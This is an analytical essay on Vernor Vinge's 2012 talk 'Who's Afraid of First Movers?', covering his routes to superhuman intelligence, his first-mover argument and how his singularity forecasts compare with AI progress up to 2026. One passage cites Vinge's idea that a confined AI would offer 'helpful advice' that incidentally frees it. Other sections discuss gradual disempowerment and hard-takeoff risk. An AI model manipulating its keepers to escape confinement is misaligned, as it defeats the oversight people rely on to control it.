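# Vernor Vinge's 2012 talk "Who's Afraid of First Movers?"

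## What did Vinge say in the talk?

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction novelist, gave the talk "Who's Afraid of First Movers?" at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in October 2012. He discussed the arrival of intelligence greater than our own and which form of it might come first. By "first mover" he meant a kind of mind, such as machine AI, or humanity joined by the Internet. Most people now use the phrase differently, to mean the first company or country to build a very powerful AI.

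Vinge (1944–2024) taught at San Diego State University until 2000, and three of his novels won the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. Outside fiction, he is best known for the idea of the technological singularity. In a 2001 interview, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA symposium, sets out the idea at length and defines the event as the creation, through technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge argued that evolution tests a design by letting animals live or die with it, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would run them faster still, and could use the same ability to design its own successors. Past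 that point, he thought, people like us could neither predict nor understand events.

The Summit was a natural place for such a talk. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, started the conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to the *Singularity Summit* page of the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The 2012 meeting was on 13 and 14 October at the Nob Hill Masonic Center. The organisers expected more than 800 people, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012).

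Vinge (2012) began *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* with the decade ahead, "the crazy teens of the 21st century". People usually dated the singularity by using Moore's law to project when computers would match the estimated computing power of a human brain. Vinge called both the projection and the estimate "highly dubious", and added that nobody had a good notion of what software the hardware would need. Estimates had differed widely at a 1992 workshop described in his 1993 essay, where some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, those two guesses are about 46 years apart. By optimistic measures, the 2010s would be the first decade with enough hardware, but Vinge concluded from this only that there would be "lots of fun surprises".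 He gave no date for the singularity.

Vinge then advised people to think in many scenarios, including ones they can barely believe. He considered the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* scenario of the next few decades, which leaves open how likely the catastrophes are. He also said he was proud of an earlier talk about futures in which the singularity never comes. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen* summarises that talk, in which large automation projects fail, with planes flying into each other, hardware development lags in turn, and strong AI never appears. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) had half-jokingly proposed a law for such a world, under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold gain in hardware then yields one fixed step in software, so a billionfold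 gain yields only nine steps.

Vinge spent most of the talk on the routes by which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. He said that he saw five obvious ones and would describe four. He never named the fifth, but it appears in his notes for another talk that summer as biomedical improvement of human intelligence. He thought that people had not looked hard enough at the range of routes, and that many of those working on them might never have heard of a singularity. Two years earlier, Vinge (2010) had estimated that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were involved. He had treated the breadth of their work as one of the strongest arguments that a singularity would happen, because if one line of research stalled, the others would continue.

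### Classical artificial intelligence

The first route, a machine that thinks, was "going very well" in Vinge's opinion. The year before, IBM's program Watson had beaten human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and he looked forward to more events like this, each covering another component of what it is to be a person.

He also expected the ideas around AI to grow stranger, and pointed to two talks from earlier that day. The economist Robin Hanson had described a society of emulated minds, which are software copies of human brains that live and work in computers. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had taken up the "incredible coincidence," as Hanson later called it in *Em Econ, London Style*, that we were born just decades before a singularity. Vinge said that probably no human had discussed such situations before 1970. He used them to defend the part of his idea that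 listeners most often resisted, which was that life after the singularity would be *unintelligible*, and not just unpredictable like any future. He meant that a friend who somehow travelled there and came back could not explain it to you.

Vinge then turned to robots. He loved their YouTube demonstrations but slightly distrusted them, and he wanted the makers to state the exact conditions under which a robot had performed. But he had also become more forgiving about those conditions. An inventor, he said, may argue for years with knowledgeable opponents who have a sound reason why something cannot work. Then the inventor does it, and they look at the result and say, "Yeah, but that's cheating." Their objection was true, but it did not apply to the inventor's solution. Vinge advised asking which outcome is essential, and then checking whether an objection, such as one based on thermodynamics,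 really rules out that outcome.

Vinge gave the example of his own lifelong prejudice against robots that work only in a prepared environment, where markers or sensors help the machine locate and identify objects. Such aids can make a very hard problem trivial. He had thought that a robot able to clean a bachelor's bathroom without such preparation would come close to qualifying as the singularity. He "sort of" still thought so, but prepared rooms no longer bothered him much because living things get the same help. He said that hundreds of millions of years of co-evolution have filled our surroundings with cues, and that we too would perform badly without them. He added that cities were going to fill up with machine-readable cues anyway.

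This is a fair point about what counts as an achievement. It is less useful for judging how far the achievement extends, because a robot that depends on markers fails wherever they are missing or wrong.

Vinge took a similar shortcut when an audience member asked about uploads, which are copies of particular people made by scanning their brains. He answered that scanning of that quality would need breakthroughs "radically different from anything that we can point our finger at". But if somebody builds a machine that passes an "industrial-strength" Turing test, meaning it can take part in any conversation as a human would, he thought it should be quite tractable to fool the machine into thinking that it is the upload of a real person. With enough biographical detail, it could convince many humans too. So if artificial general intelligence arrives, he said, "we will immediately get something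 that says it's an upload". He added that a society like Hanson's might grow from such machines, though he thought Hanson had the scanning method in mind.

The word "fooling" suggests that Vinge did not believe these machines were the people they claimed to be. His answer was about their effect on the world, which might not depend on whether they were.

### Intelligence amplification

In the second route, humans stay at the centre and closely coupled computers make them smarter. Vinge borrowed his picture of this route from the novelist David Brin ("David Grinn" in the transcript). In that picture, the machine is an extra neocortex that provides the processing power, and the human provides what humans have always been best at, "wanting things". The entry for Vinge in the *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) list of talk descriptions mentions only this route, so it gives a rather narrow idea of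 what he said.

Vinge coined the term "extreme UI" (extreme user interface) for the technical goal. A person using one must look much like a person without it, and its help must come as quickly and conveniently as that of the person's own mental faculties. He said he could already pass for an expert on cinema, provided nobody saw or heard him typing. An extreme UI would deliver the same answers about as fast as a person remembers things.

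Vinge favoured contests as a way to advance intelligence amplification. In 1993 he had proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, because this might do for intelligence amplification what admitting computers had done for AI. By 2012 he could report that such tournaments existed, and he wanted to extend the idea to other activities, perhaps with prizes for an interface as convenient as the mental faculty it supports. He saw all this as a first step towards the ultimate version, in which the humans themselves become the greater-than-human intelligence.

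That prospect raises a difficulty for Vinge's claim about unintelligibility. Vinge said the roboticist Hans Moravec had put it to him on a riverboat in Pittsburgh in 1982. Moravec told him that he did not mind the term "singularity", but that somebody who enhanced their own intelligence in step with the hardware would go through the change smoothly and understand it throughout. He added that he intended to "ride that curve" himself.

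Vinge offered no rebuttal in the talk. Moravec's objection seems right for the person who rides, but in making it he concedes the point for everyone who stays behind. Even the rider may lose something. In his 1993 essay, Vinge imagined a mind that keeps growing and eventually looks back, and asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the soul it used to be. Even if each step makes sense to the person taking it, the person who set out might still not understand the one who arrives.

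### Digital Gaia

The third route is Digital Gaia, Vinge's name for all the world's networked embedded microprocessors, considered as one system. He asked the audience to imagine a processor in every manufactured object, and guessed that the world was about five percent of the way there. No single device would be especially smart, but each would record what and where it is, exchange messages with neighbours a few metres away, and through them reach any other device on the network. Many would have sensors, and some would have effectors, parts that act on the physical world. In places with few manufactured objects, free-floating devices would do the same job. Once this was in place, he said, "reality itself would wake up".

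Vinge had already used this image in 1993, when he wrote that our artefacts as a whole might seem to waken suddenly. Three months before the Summit, *The Singularity and Schools* (Socrates, 2012) excerpted an interview in which he called Digital Gaia "probably the weirdest of all possibilities" because it looks like animism, the belief that objects have spirits. The idea had also appeared in the work of the novelist Karl Schroeder, whom Vinge mentions in his 2010 notes and cites near the end of the talk (the transcript gives the name as "Carl Schrader"). In one of Schroeder's books, the dust motes are so powerful that they evolve an aircraft on the spot if somebody asks for one.

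Vinge said the danger lies in how much we rely on objects to behave predictably. He held up a ballpoint pen and noted that everyone knew what would happen if he let go. Everyone also knew that the doors at the end of the room were still there, whether or not they were locked. He feared that a world run by Digital Gaia would have "all the firm respectable stability that we currently associate with financial markets", and that people would start to game it.

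He did not spell out a mechanism, but the comparison suggests one. A share price depends on how traders and programs respond to each other, so it can collapse without any change in the underlying business. If networked software controls a door or a bridge, its behaviour also depends on signals from everywhere else, and on anyone who has learned to manipulate them. The machine cues that had reconciled Vinge to robots in prepared rooms would belong to the same network, so someone could falsify the cues that make a city easy for robots to read.

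Vinge had been more hopeful about the comparison in an earlier interview, Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*. There he predicted the same market-like volatility for physical reality, but said that economic ties already let us trust strangers thousands of miles away. At the Summit, he told a questioner that Digital Gaia scared him more than any other route. He had no opinion about how to fix the financial markets, and even less of one about how to deal with Digital Gaia.

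### Humans plus the Internet

Vinge based his closing argument about first movers on the last route, which combines the Internet, its databases and computers, the algorithms they can run, and hundreds of millions of people. By then he was also calling such a combination a "group mind". Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a talk of that name at Singularity University, which he recommended to the Summit audience for its classification of crowdsourcing projects.

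Vinge said he used to dismiss crowdsourcing because "when it comes to cognition, biology doesn't have legs", meaning that brains do not improve the way computers do. He changed his mind because of the number of brains already in place. The world had "seven billion machines that can pass the Turing Test", and he called them an installed base, the computer industry's term for equipment that customers already own. Their intellectual power counts only if people are comfortable enough to take part and have the means to do so, but hundreds of millions already did, and he thought the result surpassed every human intellectual institution of the past. He had been somewhat less dismissive than he suggested, since his 1993 essay credited the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, with helping to keep the period's computer systems running.

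Vinge gave two kinds of example. The first was Foldit ("Folded" in the transcript), an online game in which players fold proteins. Few people matter to the outcome, but the network makes it possible to find them. Some players without biological training, he said, are better than trained molecular biologists at seeing how a protein will fold. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* reports a later competition on a related task that supports his claim. Trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and automatic algorithms all built models of one protein from experimental data, and a team of Foldit players produced the most accurate structure.

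The other kind uses many people to recognise patterns in a very large set of data. Vinge recalled astronomers who expected an analysis to take a year or so and had it done within 100 hours. He named no project, but the story closely resembles Galaxy Zoo's, which began asking the public to sort photographs of galaxies by shape in July 2007. Its founders had hoped for 5,000 volunteers making one classification each a day. At that rate, according to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), looking at about a million galaxies five times each would take three years. Forty hours after the launch, classifications were coming in at 60,000 an hour.

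*A Zoo of Galaxies* (2013) gives a total of about eight million classifications after ten days. At that average pace, the five million the founders had planned for would take some 150 hours, so Vinge's figure is a little generous but of the right order. By the following April, more than 100,000 volunteers had together classified each of some 900,000 images an average of 38 times, and astronomers could estimate how far to trust each classification from how much the volunteers agreed.

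## Who did Vinge expect to move first, and does his argument hold?

Vinge saw a good chance that humans plus the Internet would become the first greater-than-human intelligence, ahead of machine AI. He answered the question in his title only at the end of his prepared remarks, and took just a few sentences over it. In order, Vinge's argument runs as follows:

1. In biology, first movers have "done terrible things to their potential competitors".
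2. This time there is a good chance that the first mover will be humans plus the Internet.
3. People cannot resist tinkering with their machines, so this first mover will not wipe the machines out.
4. Because it is "profoundly human", it gives us a very good chance of being in a position to guide the other routes safely.
5. The outcome will be wildly different forms of cognition, or "different species of mind", and these will help the whole kingdom of life.

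Vinge hedged more than his cheerful tone suggests. If "a good chance" means 70 percent and "a very good chance" means 80, both come true 56 percent of the time. Even then, people would only be in a position to guide, and they could waste it. He did not discuss what they should do if machine AI arrived first.

The remark about tinkering may seem odd because people who fear advanced AI usually fear that machines will wipe out humans. Vinge also worried about the opposite case, for reasons his earlier writings explain.

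### Where the argument came from

By 2012, Vinge had suspected for almost twenty years that the Internet might lead to the Singularity first. In his 1993 essay, he listed projects for using computers to make people smarter. He wrote that the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was advancing fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". A slightly changed version of the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) keeps the remark about speed but leaves out the prediction.

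The essay also explains why he cared which mind came first instead of trying to stop them all. He thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". But he thought people could still influence the starting conditions. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and admitted that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

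But he did not yet think a human route was safe. He had hoped to show that intelligence amplification was clearly safer than AI, and concluded only that it might give people more options. An informal reviewer had warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that even an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind could look like a nightmare.

Vinge (2005) credited a sharper version of the warning to his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis argued that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in their brains, which may be suicidal in present circumstances, while a machine designed from scratch could be much less destructive. He said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to be first, and he patted himself on the chest. Vinge accepted everything except this last claim. Since nobody could ban secret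 military research on amplification, he wanted public research to get much more encouragement and to benefit as many people as possible, because "humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

The 2012 argument begins with this faith in large numbers of people. Vinge also expressed that faith in his notes for his 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, where he wrote that people who have hope, information and communication quickly start behaving "with wisdom exceeding the elites".

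Vinge (2010) used the term "first-movers" in notes for an AI conference in July 2010, where he asked what would happen if most or all of the routes to greater intelligence succeeded. He had thought the best precedent for the singularity was the rise of humans among the animals, but now he thought the Cambrian explosion might be a better one. A great variety of complex life forms appeared within some millions of years, about half a billion years ago, and he thought the coming era could see as much variety in decades. A major question was whether all the possible kinds of mind would come to exist, or whether the first movers would block them. This explains the remark about tinkering. If humans move first, the machines come later, and Vinge wanted to know that they would get their chance.

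In the same notes he called humans and their near-term enhancements "a form of first-mover", which could keep up with early events and "perhaps even influence them". Vinge (2011) went a little further, writing that humanity plus computer networks "provides hope" of guiding the other routes toward safe outcomes. *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, his host's account of the talk he gave in summer 2012, describes tools for combining human thinking as a "more probably benign" path than AI. By October, he spoke of a very good chance. The success of crowdsourcing may have made him more confident, but his examples were folding proteins and sorting galaxies, neither of which required the crowd to control anything dangerous.

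### What happens to the losers?

Vinge did not say at the Summit which biological first movers he had in mind. In 2010 he had asked a more basic question, "What is the unit of natural selection in this new era?", and thought the answer might matter more than anything else for long-term optimism. A unit of selection is whatever survives or disappears through competition, such as a gene or an animal. If whole minds are the unit, a mind that loses a contest dies, but if the unit is a method or a piece of knowledge, the loser can copy the winner and carry on.

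Vinge's 1996 essay *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* makes the case for the gentler kind of competition. He pointed out that bacteria pass genes directly to one another across a very broad range of types, so losers often contribute to later solutions along with winners. He described the bacterial kingdom as a library of some four billion years of solutions. Most business corporations also survive competition, and a failed company's knowledge can still be used elsewhere. He expected superhuman minds to compete in much the same way, merging for large problems and splitting up for smaller ones, with the losers continuing to take part.

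This is plausible for machines that can copy parts of themselves to each other. It is harder to believe of humans. Vinge expected competition to be gentle because the boundaries between minds would be low, but unless humans changed a great deal, they would be connected to the other minds only by slow speech and text. It is also unclear how much comfort a person should take from the survival of their knowledge. Vinge admitted that this world would still be frightening, because it undermines the idea of a persistent self.

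One of his examples counts against the advantage of being first. Oxygen poisons strictly anaerobic bacteria, which lived on Earth before the air contained much of it. Almost two billion years ago, rising oxygen drove them from the open surface and latecomers took over, though their descendants survive in niches. Humans plus the Internet could likewise move first and end up surviving in a niche.

Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge agreed that humans have never dominated bacteria and thought that superhumans might likewise coexist with humans. Perhaps they would prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star. Unfortunately, he added, second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck where humans live.

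### Does being first give lasting control?

Vinge had long objected to crowdsourcing on the grounds that brains do not improve as computers do, and this remains a problem even if the crowd moves first. In his 2010 notes, Vinge wrote that the human side can never have more than a few billion people, however good the networks become, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom".

Vinge could answer that a group mind contains computers too, so it can improve along with them. But the people in it would slow it down. Suppose that human reading, thinking and arguing take up half the time a group mind spends on a problem. Even infinitely fast computers would then only double its speed. To go faster still, it would have to leave people out of more of the work, which would make it less "profoundly human", the quality that led Vinge to trust it. I think this is the most serious problem with his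 argument.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any takeover. It argues that companies will have economic reasons to replace people with more competitive machines, and will use their growing wealth to win over governments and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has little incentive to represent its citizens. It may also have AI tools for influencing them, which would make it harder for them to organise. All this could happen inside the network of humans and computers that Vinge hoped would be in charge.

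*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs a defence, because people who notice what is happening may interrupt the progress. A group mind might be good at noticing, but it would still have to act before its human members lost the power to do so.

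People might need control only briefly if they used it to set good starting conditions, but those conditions would have to last after much more capable minds had reasons to change them. Vinge had argued in 1993 that two obvious arrangements would fail. He thought a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He also thought built-in rules would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. He did not explain in 2012 what a group mind could do that would last longer.

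In his 2010 notes, Vinge gave a reason for hope that does not depend on who moves first. He thought machines might never overcome some of their weaknesses relative to living things, and that even if they did, later minds should welcome ordinary humans as "the all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. He had been less hopeful in 1998, when he thought superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and little need for those who stayed behind. Even if the later view is right, humans could survive as a backup without having any say in how things are run.

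### Is a human first mover a safe one?

Gannis's objection applies to crowds as well as to enhanced individuals. Wide participation makes it harder for a small elite to use its new powers against everyone else, but everyone who joins brings some of the baggage. Crowds are best at correcting mistakes that people make independently, and much less good at correcting a fear or hatred that people share. For example, if any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging the judgments of even a billion people leaves at least a quarter of the variance of one person's error.

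Vinge knew that group minds could go bad. In notes for another 2010 talk, about what he called new populisms, Vinge (2010) treated online groups as new kinds of animals. One way to classify them was by malignancy, meaning whether they harass, steal, kill or blow things up. His examples included consumer cooperatives, vigilantes and Al Qaeda. He warned that one group might secretly run another as a puppet, and that outsiders might hijack a group, infiltrate it or feed it misinformation. He was especially worried about nationalistic populism in a large country, where a government might encourage a movement behind network barriers and then find that the movement had taken over its policies. He left these warnings out of his Summit talk, though he repeated many of them in his 2012 talk on group minds, where he also worried that people would outsource their moral responsibility.

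The notes also describe technology as a race between "Makers" and "Breakers", in which progress gives more power to people who want to destroy things and breaking is always easier than making. Vinge replied that the vast majority of people are good-hearted and mostly want to get on with their own lives. Networks could reward them for taking part constructively and bring together groups that otherwise dislike each other. A broad and good-natured populism, with up to billions of members from all parts of humanity, might be the only thing that could give the Makers an edge. His main evidence was Wikipedia, which he would once have expected the Breakers to cripple.

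Wikipedia is encouraging, but it is unusually easy to repair. An editor can restore an old version of a page in seconds, which nobody can do for a city. A good-hearted majority also helps less when one person can cause enormous harm. If only one participant in a million is a Breaker, a group of a billion contains a thousand. Vinge gave some reasons to think a broad and good-natured group mind is possible, but he did not show that it would arrive before a nationalistic one.

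The human love of tinkering will probably keep people from wiping out their machines, but it may also lead them to switch on one that they cannot control. In 1993 Vinge imagined the surprised researchers who set off the singularity protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". His 2005 notes include a "random, innocent experiment" among the possible causes of a transition that takes only hours or days.

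### How would the crowd reduce the risks?

The first questioner after the talk asked Vinge how this would work in practice. He said he was tempted not to answer, because working out the answer was one reason to need something as smart as the group mind. He then called the group mind a tool for looking at more possibilities and more ways of dealing with whatever could go wrong.

That is a reasonable account of how a crowd might find dangers and remedies, but not of how it would get anyone to adopt the remedies. A Foldit player who finds the right shape for a protein has solved the problem, but someone who finds a serious flaw in an AI project still has to persuade its owners to stop. Earlier that year, in *A singularity sensation*, Vinge had told Costello that large networked populations could solve problems if they had "the proper automation", but he did not describe automation that would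 settle such a conflict. In 1993 he had warned that software for making teams work better was unsuitable for political meetings, where it "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

Vinge comes closest to describing a mechanism in his notes on new populisms. He described "analyst pools", groups of specialists who would give real-time guidance to a small team, such as the managers of a nuclear power plant. The pools would need procedures for swapping experts in and out quickly, and a modern version of *Robert's Rules of Order*, a standard manual for running meetings, to coordinate analysts who disagreed. Vinge admitted that he had introduced these technologies in his novel *Rainbows End* with "vague handwaving". Still, analyst pools would have given the questioner something more definite to consider. They would help most where the people in charge already wanted advice,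 since the managers would still decide whether to follow it.

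## What did Vinge forecast in his later years, and how have the forecasts fared?

Vinge gave no date at the Summit, but he had given one in 1993 and kept to it for at least 25 years. He wrote then that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive "during the next thirty years", that is, by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated the 2030 limit in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011) and again in Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018).

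| Date | Source | Forecast | Condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | Vinge | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | None attached to the dates |
| July 2010 | Vinge | Same schedule | "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" |
| August 2011 | Ottinger | Surprised if not by 2030 | "Barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war" |
| April 2018 | Think:Act Magazine | Surprised if not by 2030 | "If such a development is possible" |

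The thirty years ended in 2023, and nothing by then had fit his description. As of December 2026, the later limit is four years away.

Vinge added the condition about catastrophes after having second thoughts about his 1993 paper. He told Marshall, in *time will tell*, that the paper should have mentioned that an unrelated disaster, such as a large nuclear war, could stop the technology. Anyone will be able to check in 2031 whether that happened. Nobody can check directly whether superhuman intelligence is possible, so the 2018 condition seems to protect the forecast from being proved wrong. But Vinge also told the magazine that only civilisation-ending catastrophes could prevent or postpone the singularity. If 2031 begins with civilisation intact and no singularity, his claim would imply that superhuman intelligence is impossible, though most people would conclude only that it was taking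 longer than he thought.

### What would count?

In 2010, Vinge said the creatures he had in mind would "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". That standard is very demanding, because a machine that outperformed every scientist at research but wrote mediocre novels would not meet it.

He did not expect anyone to need a careful definition to recognise the Singularity, though. Gizmodo put the words "very obvious" in the headline of its 2011 interview, and The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be 'very obvious'* (2011) quotes from the accompanying video. The signs would include real-world events that no human could explain, and meeting people who said it had happened and who could outperform you in everything you did. He joked that if it still had not happened by 2070, enthusiasts would insist that it had and that you never noticed, so he could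 not easily defend his own forecast that way.

The closest thing to such a sign has come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several checking programs.

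Vinge had happened to use the same problem as an example. He told Marshall that if the singularity came through intelligence amplification, you might wake up with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that seemed as obvious as balancing your cheque book had a few weeks before. Almost the reverse happened, because mathematicians could trust the proof but had no readable explanation of it. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

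This partly fits Vinge's first sign, but it falls well short of his definition, because mathematics is one dimension among many and a human did a good deal of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In the subheading, Williams asks whether the result is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If Vinge was right about how obvious the singularity would be, the need to ask suggests that it hasn't happened.

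The bathroom that Vinge mentioned in the talk is a different sort of test, and robots have made some progress on it. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a model called π0.5, which controlled wheeled robots with arms in homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, made beds and wiped up spills, though they also made mistakes. Vinge used to object that such machines needed prepared surroundings, which these robots did without. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid NEO that October, it planned to have human operators take over remotely for chores the robot had not learned. A robot that needs such help has not passed the test, and even one that passed would show little about the creative dimensions in Vinge's definition.

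Prominent AI researchers now give dates close to Vinge's. Demis Hassabis, who leads research at Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg thinks it more likely than not that a "minimal AGI" will exist before 2028.

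Both men forecast a less capable machine than Vinge did. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and Legg's minimal version need only do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Vinge thought in 1993 that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could surely build a better one shortly afterwards. If Hassabis is right, the human-level machine will arrive between late 2028 and late 2029, leaving between one and a little over two years to build the better one. Whether that is enough depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development.

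### How much is such a date worth?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the same Summit that most predicted dates for AGI were worth very little. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that people will finish if enough of them keep at it, such as making the next Michael Bay blockbuster, and past cases give a fair idea of how long it takes. As an example of insight, he asked whether anyone could guess when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis, which took another fourteen years.

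Armstrong complained that many forecasters are predicting insight but treat it as grind. They work out when computers will match the brain in some respect, then assume that intelligence will follow. Vinge had done much the same in 1993, when he based his thirty-year forecast "largely" on the trend in hardware. By 2012 he called both the trend and the estimate of the brain's power highly dubious, yet he repeated the 2030 limit in 2018.

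Armstrong had 95 predictions of when AGI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Two typical ones could easily differ by 20 years, and about a third of them put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, which is near enough to be worth working on but too far away for anyone to be proved wrong soon. Vinge's limit, the end of 2030, was 18 years away when he spoke, so it fell inside this suspicious range. But he kept the same date, which had been almost 38 years away in 1993 and was under 13 years away in 2018. His forecast can therefore be proved wrong, unlike one that always puts AGI 20 years ahead.

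In *How We're Predicting AI*, the paper behind the talk, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which had been misread as recording whether an expert had made it. Both men accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by group and found that 54 percent of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 47 percent for futurists. AGI researchers may have been more optimistic than their colleagues because they knew more, or because optimism had led them to choose the work. The wide disagreement among forecasters does not depend on the misread column.

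Armstrong advised widening the range in both directions, and his own 80 percent estimate was 5 to 100 years. That range, 2017 to 2112, is unlikely to be proved wrong, but it is too wide to help much with planning. Recent forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and it would have been more accurate to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18.

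Nobody knows whether that correction also holds over longer periods. If it does, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, and Vinge's limit falls in the middle of that range.

### Did he stop expecting a hard takeoff?

Vinge worried about the speed of the change as well as its date. In 2005, he contrasted a soft takeoff, which takes years, with a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He saw plenty of reason for hope about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. He thought one way a hard takeoff could happen was as "the chaotic climax of a military arms race".

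He defended the possibility in 2008, although most of his friends thought it terribly unlikely. In an interview that March, published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he gave two reasons. Early humans learned to hunt new prey far faster than the prey could evolve a defence, so something smarter than humans might have a similar speed advantage over us. He also cited the Slammer worm, malicious software that, as he recalled, had reached the world's vulnerable computers in about 20 minutes.

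That June he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reported this as his view of what would "probably" happen, but in the passage it quotes, he describes it only as a possibility. Neither of his reasons is very strong. A computer worm spreads quickly because it copies one finished program, whereas a mind improving itself has to discover something new at each step and may have to wait for experiments or hardware.

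By 2010 Vinge was paying more attention to how many routes were advancing at once. He called them "concurrent and interacting", and said that watching them felt more like watching an avalanche than following a trend. His 2012 talk covers four routes but not takeoff speed. His interviews show that he still considered a hard takeoff possible. He told Ottinger in 2011 that very quick transitions were probably dangerous. He told Marshall that the Internet route looked like a plausible soft takeoff, while the others might go either way, perhaps depending on whether there was a military arms race. He added that his overall opinion had not changed very much over the years.

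In 2018 Vinge still called the speed of the transition perhaps the most dangerous issue. He also broadened the definition of a hard takeoff, telling Think:Act Magazine that one might last "just a few months (or a few hours!)". He thought a group mind could be "the softest of takeoffs", which would give people time to react. This is another reason for his hope that a group mind would come first.

If a takeoff has begun, it has been a soft one so far, because AI has improved over years and in public. A hard takeoff could still follow, since Vinge expected that kind to give little warning. A soft takeoff would make his 2030 forecast harder to judge. He said in 2005 that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended, which seems to conflict with his claim that there would not be any question. Both statements could be true if people looking back agreed that it had happened and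 argued only about the year. But at the end of 2030 they might still be in the middle of it, unable to settle whether he had won.

### Did group minds take the lead?

In the notes for his summer 2012 talk on group minds, Vinge made a forecast with a much nearer date. He imagined groups whose members had deep computer support in real time. Personal aides would supplement their judgment, supply statistics for their private questions and help them weigh risks. He argued that this "would make the Public the most powerful intellectual player of 2013-2019", though some people might think it suppressed human intelligence.

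The support did not arrive in time. Search engines and smartphones supplied facts quickly in those years, but for most people, the first assistant that could discuss a personal decision at length was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Even then, each user talked privately with a company's model, and nothing combined the users' judgments into a group judgment.

Vinge had also thought in 1993 that amplifying people was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human. Protein folding, one of his examples in the talk, shows how this could be true at first and then stop being true. In 2011 Foldit players modelled an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough for scientists to work out its structure, after more than a decade of failed attempts. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved a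 median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the field's main blind test, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

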